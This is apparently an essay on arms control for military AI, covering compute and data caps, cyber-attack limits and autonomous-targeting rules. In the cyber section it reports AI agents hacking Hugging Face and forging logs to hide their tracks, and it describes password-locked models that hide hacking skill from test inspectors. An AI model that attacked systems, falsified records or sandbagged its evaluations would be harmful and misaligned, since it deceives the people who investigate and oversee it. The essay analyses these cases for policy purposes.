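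Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* compared existing models with the threshold and found that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research, was trained with about six times the threshold amount of compute. (The formula gives the same result, since 100 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens come to 6 × 10^23 FLOP.) More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. An American order probably could not have made the Chinese developers report anything, and a military threshold would have the same weakness unless all the main rivals signed.

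The word "primarily" left a gap in the lower threshold. Galactica-120B, a language model, was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and partly on biological databases, but most of its data was ordinary text, so the threshold probably didn't apply to it. Epoch AI pointed out that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could use all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and still not count as trained primarily on biological data.

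A military threshold with the same wording would be just as easy to avoid. State B could train its hacking model on 40% exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, and 60% ordinary code. The ordinary code would probably improve the model. Negotiators could count the total amount of military data instead of its share, but inspectors would then have to check the data as well as the computation.

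President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The order had lasted less than 15 months, too short to show whether the biological threshold was useful. The revocation is weak evidence against the threshold, because Trump cancelled dozens of Biden's orders that day, on subjects from energy to prisons.

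### Does computation track military danger?

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that compute thresholds in general rely on scaling laws, which are regular patterns in how models improve as developers train them on a larger scale. Fujimoto and Benz also need the pattern to be tighter for military abilities than for others. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, but there is some indirect evidence from biology, hacking and simulated crises.

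Biology is a useful comparison because its models are also specialised, but the evidence there is mixed. Epoch AI's study of the executive order found that protein models had benefited greatly from scale, and that xTrimoPGLM-100B beat smaller models on most tests. But Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models, concluded that the availability and quality of data seem to limit progress more than computation does. It added that computation might matter even less for abilities that people could misuse.

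Only a small share of the models in the survey had estimates of training computation, which ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Outsiders find it much harder to estimate computation for biological models than for language models because the designs of biological models vary so much. Software for radar, sonar and video is also varied, so inspectors who saw only a finished military model might struggle to estimate how much computation was used to train it.

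Hacking fits the hypothesis better. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the new model as the older Kimi K3 with much more computation spent on post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training grew. But the same training improved its coding, financial research and other skills. More computation made the model more dangerous, but this is no evidence that hacking ability depends more closely on computation than civilian skills do.

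A cap on training compute is less suited to the danger that Fujimoto and Benz describe in most detail, which is that language models could escalate a crisis. They cite experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models made decisions for countries in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues later tested 12 newer models and found that better reasoning did not solve the problem. Neither experiment was designed to measure the effect of training compute. But Llama-2-Chat, which probably took far less computation to train than GPT-4, tended to escalate too, so a lower cap would not obviously have helped. A rule against letting language models decide when to attack would address this danger more directly.

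The hypothesis therefore seems plausible for software that learns to hack or fight by trial and error, but weak for software that recognises objects. A single limit for all military AI would be either too loose for target recognition or too strict for almost everything else.

### How better methods erode the limit

A compute limit that works at first becomes less effective as algorithms and data improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP (10^24 ÷ 3^4) after four years.

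| Years from now | FLOP needed if efficiency doubles each year | FLOP needed if it triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^21 |

If efficiency triples each year, then after a little more than four years State B could develop the ability without crossing a 10^22 threshold. If efficiency only doubles each year, this would take between six and seven years. The threefold rate is an assumption, but gains of about this size do happen. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot said that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's.

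Progress on large language models may not carry over to a sonar classifier. A ban on general AI could also slow that progress by restricting research on training methods, although under the MIRI agreement engineers could keep making narrow military software more efficient.

Negotiators could plan to lower the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full approval from the European Parliament, and a treaty could give its technical body a similar power. But to cancel out a threefold yearly gain, a limit of 10^22 FLOP would have to fall to 1.2 × 10^20 within four years. State A's targeting model needs that much compute, which one chip can supply in less than a week, and inspectors could not find every room containing one such chip.

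They could also limit "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this measure. If State B's methods were three times as efficient as the standard ones, each of its operations would count as three. But State B would have to reveal how efficient its methods were, and it would gain by understating this.

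### What a data limit would cover

If data holds narrow systems back more than computation does, a cap on data might work better. Three kinds of military data are scarce enough to consider capping: classified images of a rival's equipment, recordings of its submarines, and collections of exploits. A treaty could limit the number of images, hours of sound or separate exploits that a state may use for training.

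Submarine recordings are probably the most attractive kind of data to limit. State B can't buy recordings of State A's submarines, so it has to collect them with ships or underwater microphones. The limit would also have a clear purpose, because if State B learned to track the submarines that carry State A's nuclear missiles, State A might fear losing its ability to retaliate and become more willing to strike first.

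But once State B has the recordings, they are as easy to copy as a model. Ten thousand hours of uncompressed single-channel sound would fit on one hard drive. State B could give inspectors hashes of the files it declared, so that it could not swap them later, but the hashes would not reveal a second drive in another building. Inspectors would be more likely to spot the ships that make the recordings, although navies have many other reasons to follow submarines.

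Satellite images pose a different problem because the photographs that states use to verify arms treaties can also train a model to recognise the tanks, aircraft and missile sites in them. A rule against collecting such photographs would weaken verification, while a ban on training with them would be very hard to check, partly because a state that showed inspectors its best images would reveal how much its satellites can see.

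Exploits are the hardest of the three to limit. Researchers publish many software flaws so that others can repair them, and a state could collect these without any secret work. State B's unpublished exploits are more valuable, but it could not prove how many it had without showing them to State A's inspectors. State A would then repair the flaws, and the exploits would stop working.

### What happened when Moonshot removed hacking data

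Moonshot made a rare measurement of what removing training data can achieve. Maier reports that the company traced K3.1 Pro's hacking skill to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It also had a version trained without these cuts, so it could compare the two.

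The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint. It had up to three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose, with the software's defences switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and their predecessor, K3, 33.3%.

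Without the cuts, the new model would have gained about 57 percentage points over K3. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth of the improvement. This doubled its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter to an attacker who needs several exploits in a row to work. But the model still solves about four-fifths of the tasks, which makes it a powerful hacking tool.

A stricter limit might achieve more. Moonshot wanted its model to remain good at programming, and understanding how code fails is part of knowing how to exploit it. The model also started from K3, which had some hacking skill before the cuts. A treaty could require developers to leave out hacking material from the start, or even much of the ordinary code, but leaving out ordinary code would make the model less useful for civilian programming and for repairing flaws.

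Moonshot's goal also differed from that of a state under a cap. It chose to weaken its model, whereas State B's cyber unit would want the strongest one it could get away with. State B could train both versions, as Moonshot did, then show inspectors the weaker one and keep the stronger one.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and synthetic data

Fine-tuning is the cheapest way around a compute limit. Suppose State B downloads a published model with 100 billion weights and trains it further on 100 million tokens about exploits. The formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^8, or 6 × 10^19 FLOP, half the compute needed to train State A's much smaller targeting model. Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that developers could often modify a finished model for a few hundred dollars.

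A treaty could count the compute used to train the original model toward a fine-tuned model's total. Nearly every fine-tuned version of a leading open model would then exceed a cap of 10^22 FLOP, so armed forces could hardly use modern general models. This rule would also close the loophole for purchased models in Fujimoto and Benz's proposal, because the compute used to train them would count. Armed forces that already depend on such models would resist the rule, and State B might disguise a modified model as one it had trained from scratch.

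Fine-tuning can also undo a data limit. Epoch AI points out that if developers leave dangerous data out of a model's training but publish its weights, someone else can restore the ability by training the model on that data. Fine-tuning is common in biology, where 253 of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey were fine-tuned versions of existing ones. State B could likewise fine-tune K3.1 Pro on its own collection of exploits.

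Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. State B could have a large general model write 20 billion tokens of worked examples and use them to train a small model with 1 billion weights. Training the small model would take 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Writing the examples would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP if the large model used 100 billion weights for each token, since producing a token takes about two operations per weight. A limit that covered only the small model's training would miss 97% of this computation. A treaty could also count the computation used to write the examples, but inspectors would have to know which of the large model's output State B had used for training.

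OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) reports that the United States has already accused the Chinese company Moonshot of covertly distilling an Anthropic model to develop its K3 model. But distillation may not transfer every skill equally well. In a joint British and American evaluation, K3 performed far worse than the leading American models at offensive hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. If the stronger model refuses most requests for exploits, the weaker one has few examples to learn from. Under a treaty, State B could avoid this problem by distilling a model of its own that did not refuse.

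A state could get around data limits by using synthetic data, which computers generate. Synthetic data can far outnumber real data, as it does for protein structures. When Epoch AI studied the executive order, the main public archive held about 213,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment, while AlphaFoldDB held 214 million predicted by AI, about a thousand times as many. State A could start with a few good photographs of a rival's tank and generate images of it from every angle and in all weathers.

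AlphaGo Zero learned Go only from the rules and from games against itself, so a limit on records of human games would not have affected it. But its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. A state that used simulation to avoid a data limit could therefore run into a compute limit, which is a reason to adopt both. Simulation is also less reliable when nobody knows the rules. For example, State B would probably have to record State A's newest submarine before it could accurately imitate the submarine's sound.

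## Could AI for cyber-attack be capped?

State B's cyber unit could avoid most limits on training by downloading a published model and fine-tuning it. The two states could instead limit the unit's work more directly, by capping its stock of unreported software flaws or its models' scores on hacking tests, or by restricting who may use those models or which targets the unit may attack.

### What AI could do in cyber operations by late 2026

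An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build an exploit for it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. By that measure, Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was a major advance.

Later versions are better still. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, a test named after the public catalogue of known software flaws. The previous version, Mythos 5.1, scored 78.3%. On another test, CyScenarioBench, the score rose from 61.7% to 76.3%.

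Some exploits have also become cheap. Firefox's developers publish repairs to the browser's code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a repair to work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such repairs into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

AI agents have broken into a real company too. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 and forged logs to cover their tracks. State A could reasonably worry that State B could use such agents to blind its air defences. The hack doesn't prove that State B could, because a military radar network may well be harder to break into than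 a technology company.

### Stocks of undisclosed flaws

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Suppose a treaty lets each state keep 50 zero-days. As with a limit on exploits for training, State B could not show its zero-days to inspectors without losing them. It could hand over hashes of 50 files instead, but the hashes would not prove that the files contained working exploits or that State B had no more zero-days.

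AI also makes the size of the stock less important than how quickly State B can refill it. At the price in the Firefox report, 50 exploits would cost about $50,000. Finding new flaws probably costs more than working backwards from a published fix, but exploits like those in the Firefox report would not count towards the cap, because the software's maker already knows about the flaw. The treaty could count every exploit that still works on somebody's computer, but then the total would change whenever people installed an update.

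This cap could help defenders, since a state above the limit would have to report flaws to the companies that can repair them. But it could also penalise them. If State A used AI to search the software in its own power grid and found 500 flaws in a week, it would break the treaty until the makers had repaired most of them. A 90-day grace period would prevent this, but it would also let State B call all its new flaws "awaiting report". A unit that found ten a day could then hold 900 at any time.

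### Scores on hacking tests

The effect of a performance cap on hacking would depend heavily on the choice of test. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's published results, in which GLM-5.3 slightly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws (on CyberGym) but was far behind at building exploits (on ExploitBench). The table applies three hypothetical caps to those scores.

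| Cap | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on CyberGym | Forbidden (84.5%) | Forbidden (83.8%) |
| 84% on CyberGym | Forbidden (84.5%) | Permitted (83.8%) |
| 60% on ExploitBench | Permitted (54.4%) | Forbidden (78.0%) |

Each state would propose the test on which its own model did worse. An index of many tests, like Epoch AI's, would make this harder. Inspectors would also have to set the running time and computation, because a model given ten minutes will usually solve less than one given six hours. They would need new, secret tasks for every visit, because if State B learned the tasks in advance, it could train the model to fail them.

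Even with secret tasks, State B could train its model to hack well only when the instructions contain a password. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) and found that a little further training on a few good examples often recovered the hidden ability. Inspectors could therefore insist on fine-tuning the model before they test it, though State B would have to give them access to the weights.

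Anthropic's November release shows an even simpler way to cheat. The company sells one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Fable 5.2 is available to the public and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is for organisations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic says that in most applications, when Fable's safeguards flag a question about hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

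An inspector who tested Fable would therefore be partly measuring Opus 4.8. State B could submit a product like Fable for inspection and give its cyber unit one like Mythos, without training a second model. To prevent this, the treaty would have to require tests with the safeguards switched off. Anthropic already reports some scores this way, including 81.3% on CVE Rediscovery for Opus 5.5, which it sells for everyday work.

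But no test of a declared model can show that State B has no better one. The test would prove a violation if the model scored high, but otherwise it would show only that the model did badly under those conditions.

A strict cap would also take the best tools away from the people who repair software. In June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, who would have found it far less useful if a treaty had capped its score. A cap only on building exploits would do less harm, since GLM-5.3's results suggest that a model can be excellent at finding flaws but much weaker at exploiting them. Defenders would still lose something, because a working exploit helps them decide which of several hundred flaws to repair first.

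### Restrictions on who may use a model

The states could turn Anthropic's system of vetted access into a treaty rule. Hospitals, banks and power companies could use the unrestricted version, for example, while military cyber units could not. Inspectors would check the list of approved users, the safeguards on the version everyone else uses, and the records of what people asked the model to do. Anthropic already keeps such records for Fable models, storing users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety.

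State B's cyber unit could get round the rule by using a hospital's account, or by running a second copy of the model on a computer that keeps no records. Inspectors who read a hospital's records might recognise an attack, but those records would also list the unrepaired flaws in the hospital's network, so State B would have a legitimate reason to refuse them access.

Vetting may keep a powerful model away from criminals and foreign spies, but a treaty has to restrain the government itself. Mythos 5 reached its first users through a programme that Anthropic ran with the US government. A government that helps decide who gets the strongest model is unlikely to exclude its own cyber command.

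Restrictions on users stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. It delayed releasing the weights for about two weeks to do security work, and planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users at first, as the news site KrASIA reported. But the company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Filtering the training data, as Moonshot did, lasts longer than a safeguard because it weakens the model itself, though further training can undo it.

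Limits on AI for cyber-attack can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in to its systems, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2, Axios reports. Tracing an attack involves asking many of the same questions as planning one. Security teams can apply to Anthropic for fuller access, but a team in the middle of an attack may not have time to do so.

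### What the open-weight gap means for a two-state cap

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The strongest open-weight model was GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that two slightly older open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

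A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Suppose State A and State B freeze their cyber AI in January at the level of the best closed models. If developers elsewhere keep up their pace, anyone will be able to download an equally good model by July or August. After that, a criminal gang could have better hacking tools than either signatory. The two states would be safer from each other only if neither downloaded the new models, and an inspector would find very little evidence of a download.

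A cap that bound both the United States and China might last longer than this. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are all Chinese, and many of the strongest closed models are American, so a cap on companies in both countries would slow most of the leading developers. A cap on only the two countries' armed forces would not, because the companies would keep developing models and the armed forces could use whatever the companies published.

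The ban on general AI would do more than the cap to stop open-weight models from improving, since these are general models that are good at hacking. But it could not recall models that people have already downloaded, so any cap below the level of the best open-weight model published before the ban would be nearly impossible to enforce. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* similarly interprets a 2026 warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that the agencies think it is already too late to restrict powerful hacking AI to well-meaning users.

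### Bans on attacking named targets

The two states could keep their tools and promise not to use them against certain targets, such as hospitals, water supplies and power grids. The pledge in the MIRI researchers' scenario is of this type, although it only forbids attacking first.

Inspectors would have nothing to measure before an attack. Afterwards, they would have to work out who was responsible, usually by comparing the attack's code, servers and methods with those of earlier attacks. State B could hire criminals to carry out the attack, or have a model imitate another country's hackers. The forged logs at Hugging Face are a sign of how AI might complicate an investigation. State B could also claim that its own agents attacked without orders, and after July 2026 that excuse would be hard to dismiss.

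Preparation for attacks is a bigger gap in the ban. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese state-backed hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had entered American energy, water and transport networks to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied involvement. Because the hackers had not switched anything off, a ban on attacks might not have covered them. A ban on entering the networks would have covered them, but spies enter networks too, and neither country is likely to give up spying.

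Defenders would lose almost nothing under such a ban, because they could still use the best models available to search for flaws, build exploits and test their own networks. The ban might also discourage attacks in peacetime, because a blackout is hard to hide even if its cause is unclear. But it would do little to ease State A's fear of losing its radar in the first minutes of a war. Even if negotiators put air-defence networks on the list, State A would learn of the violation only after the war had started.

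### Why scholars doubt cyber arms control

Limits on cyber-weapons were hard to agree on before today's AI. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, two American scholars of cyber conflict, set out the main obstacles in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018). States cannot easily measure each other's strength in cyberspace, so they don't know what a fair limit would be. They are also unsure what cyber-weapons would achieve in a war, and they have no good way to monitor compliance.

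AI has weakened the first objection a little. Governments can now compare commercial models on public tests, and inspectors can count the chips a unit needs to run thousands of copies of a model. But State B's strength also depends on its people, its secret models and the networks it has already entered, which test scores don't show.

The second objection may have become stronger. Mythos gained almost 15 percentage points on CyScenarioBench from one version to the next, so a government that signed a cap today could not predict how valuable the weapon it gave up would be in a year. An exploit can also stop working overnight if the target installs an update. Governments tend to keep weapons of uncertain value in case they turn out to matter.

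Thomas Reinhold, Christian Reuter and colleagues tried to get round the monitoring problem with *ExTRUST* (2023), a scheme that lets states compare their stocks of exploits without showing them to each other. Each state uses a standard form to describe the flaws its exploits rely on, so that two states with the same flaw enter the same description. The states then find the matches using secure multi-party computation, a method of calculating with encrypted data from several parties, which reveals nothing about the flaws they don't share.

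Suppose State A has 200 exploits, State B has 150, and 20 appear on both lists. The states could report those 20 flaws to the software's makers, leaving them with 180 and 130. Each would lose relatively little, because an exploit is worth less if the enemy has it too and may already have protected itself against it. Everyone who uses the software would be safer.

The scheme deals cleverly with secrecy, but it would not enforce a cap. A state could leave its best exploits off the list, and the comparison does not check how many it has. The overlap between two governments' stockpiles might also be small. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find and disclose only about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. This figure measures public disclosure rather than overlap,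 but it suggests that most of a state's stockpile could survive.

AI could make the scheme more useful. If State A and State B search the same programs with similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so more of their exploits will match. The models would also help them find replacements, but each round would still get some flaws repaired.

Another reply to the sceptics is that rivals can agree on conduct without counting anything. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security company FireEye reported the following year that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in 2014, before the promise, and American officials later accused China of breaking it. This precedent therefore gives only modest support to a ban on attacking named targets.

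### What Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026

The United States and China agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By September, cyber-attacks were on the American agenda. Sources told Reuters, in a report published by The Jerusalem Post, that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring attacks directed by AI. They said it had also suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks, and that it was worried China might develop a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

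The American proposals concerned watching for attacks and warning each other about them, and included none of the four caps. If the companies did police themselves, the result would look most like a restriction on users and would not apply to either country's armed forces.

The summit that month produced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other. A cyber-attack by runaway agents would be an obvious candidate. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

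In November, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could eventually help with a cap on test scores, since inspectors from both sides would need to trust the same methods. But Bessent presented the exchange as a way to manage shared risks, and the military promise he announced after the summit was about human involvement in decisions, not hacking.

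Bessent's other remarks suggest why the United States might refuse an equal cap on hacking ability, which would take away its lead over China. In a CNBC interview in May, he doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. After the Shenzhen summit, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

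## Could autonomous targeting be capped?

Governments already have draft rules for autonomous weapons, but not for hacking AI. Their experts agreed on the draft in September 2026, after more than ten years of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts especially harmful weapons. The rules are mostly functional limits on how an army may use autonomous weapons and how much control people must keep over them, and they do not cap the number of drones.

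### The steps of an attack

An attack has roughly five steps, and software can take any of them. The table shows who does what in four kinds of system.

| Step | Piloted drone | Decision-support software | Drone that steers itself at the end | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find possible targets | Person | Software | Person | Software |
| Identify them | Person | Software | Person | Software |
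| Select one | Person | Software suggests | Person | Software |
| Approve the attack | Person | Person | Person | Nobody |
| Strike | Person | Person, with a separate weapon | Software | Software |

A weapon is autonomous if its software can choose a particular target and strike it with no further decision by a person. Decision-support software leaves both steps to people. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an explainer from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), gives the example of a vision system that points out objects to its operator but cannot respond to them.

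Human approval can mean very little. The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) pointed out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that the Pentagon's rules let a "semi-autonomous" weapon find and rank targets as long as an operator "selected" them. The rules did not say whether the operator had to put a cursor on the target or could just say "Go". In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts examined every target independently.

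The CCW experts chose a definition based on capability. According to a United Nations transcript of their September session, the chair explained that a system's purpose and primary function do not matter. A drone that people normally pilot would therefore count if it could also attack by itself, much as START counted bombers by what they could carry. The chair also distinguished between targets and types of target. A weapon falls inside the definition if officers tell it to attack "tanks" and it selects which ones, but it may fall outside if they send it against a particular column of tanks that they have picked out.

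### A separate category for AI weapons

The CCW definition also leaves out systems that only advise, such as Lavender. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate category of AI-powered autonomous weapons that would include them. A system belongs in this category if it depends on machine learning in a way that creates risks specific to AI, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain, and if the AI contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with or without human oversight.

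These criteria exclude the Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s that homes in on radar signals by itself, because its simple tracking software behaves predictably. They include Lavender and the American targeting system Maven, even though people make the final decision. They might also include a program that sorts satellite photographs for a targeting team, so the category could cover much of a modern army's intelligence work.

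Simmons-Edler and colleagues want to ban AI from nuclear launch decisions and from giving orders to soldiers. For everything else, they propose shared testing standards that a voluntary group of states would keep revising. Each government would test its own weapons, though the group could coordinate audits and check compliance. The standards could prevent some terrible accidents, but they would not cap autonomous targeting, because a drone that passed a demanding test in forests, deserts and cities would be a better weapon than one that failed.

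### The limits on offer

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has done the most to spell out stricter rules. In a June paper, the ICRC (2026) wrote that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons", only the most unacceptable ones. In August it joined the UN Secretary-General in asking for two prohibitions. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), these would cover unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people.

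The experts' draft already included the first. According to ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects a force cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It also required the weapons to be "adequately" predictable and reliable. How strict that requirement is depends on how states interpret "adequately". If State A's drone mistakes a bus for a tank once in 500 attacks, State A will probably consider the drone adequately reliable, but State B probably won't.

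The draft did not ban targeting people. The ICRC proposed adding a ban on any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and terrorists would acquire these weapons.

Other limits restrict the scale of an attack. An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), listed limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. State A might program a drone to strike once, only at a radar, within an area of 20 square kilometres and a period of 30 minutes. The text left the numbers to each army, so an enemy would find it hard to judge compliance. State B would see where the drone struck but would not know the boundaries State A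 had set.

The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it is carrying troops, but unlike a tank, it can return to civilian use, such as carrying schoolchildren, before the drone arrives. Earlier versions of the draft had this restriction, but the July 2026 version did not.

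### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The experts' final report went to a conference of the CCW's members in Geneva in November. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules and more than 70 ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. But the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

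Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened over the week. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but the account is detailed. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and during the night an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft on the screen was still a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and an hour and a half later "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

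The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide its legal force afterwards. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

The main positions were as follows:

- **The United States** preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In the same month, President Trump agreed with President Xi that humans should be involved in military AI decisions.
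- **Russia** argued that existing law already covers these weapons. It cited its own 2024 working paper, which said the talks had to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.
- **China** has been harder to place. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whose features include that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they learn to exceed human expectations. An army could meet that standard by fitting an off switch. In 2024 the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* listed China among the countries that opposed a treaty or were undecided.
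- **European states** were divided on how hard to push. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were in the group leading the campaign for a treaty, with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. France, Germany and five other European countries had proposed in 2022 to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Britain was on the Arms Control Association's 2024 list with China. Switzerland defended the November compromise as a "significant step forward".

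Turkey, which makes the Kargu attack drone, put its reservations on record in September. It would accept the experts' report only on the understanding that references to human control did not require "constant direct human control" and that the work was not a step towards a binding treaty. It also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

The supporters could write a treaty outside the CCW, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority would be enough to start, and the treaty might eventually make some autonomous weapons disreputable even among states that refused to sign. But the United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty. A cap is useful to a state only if its rival also accepts it, so a treaty without the main military powers would do little for a government worried about one of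 them.

### Checking human control after an attack

The physicists Gubrud and Altmann suggested checking attacks after they happen, because inspectors cannot rule out in advance that a semi-autonomous weapon will be made fully autonomous, a change that may take only a software switch. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) restates the scheme with some additions.

Suppose State A's operator fires a missile from a drone at a truck. A recorder in the control station saves what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. A second device calculates a hash of this recording and stores the hash with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because everyone knows exactly how it works. The station sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the drone. That box separately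 records when the missile left.

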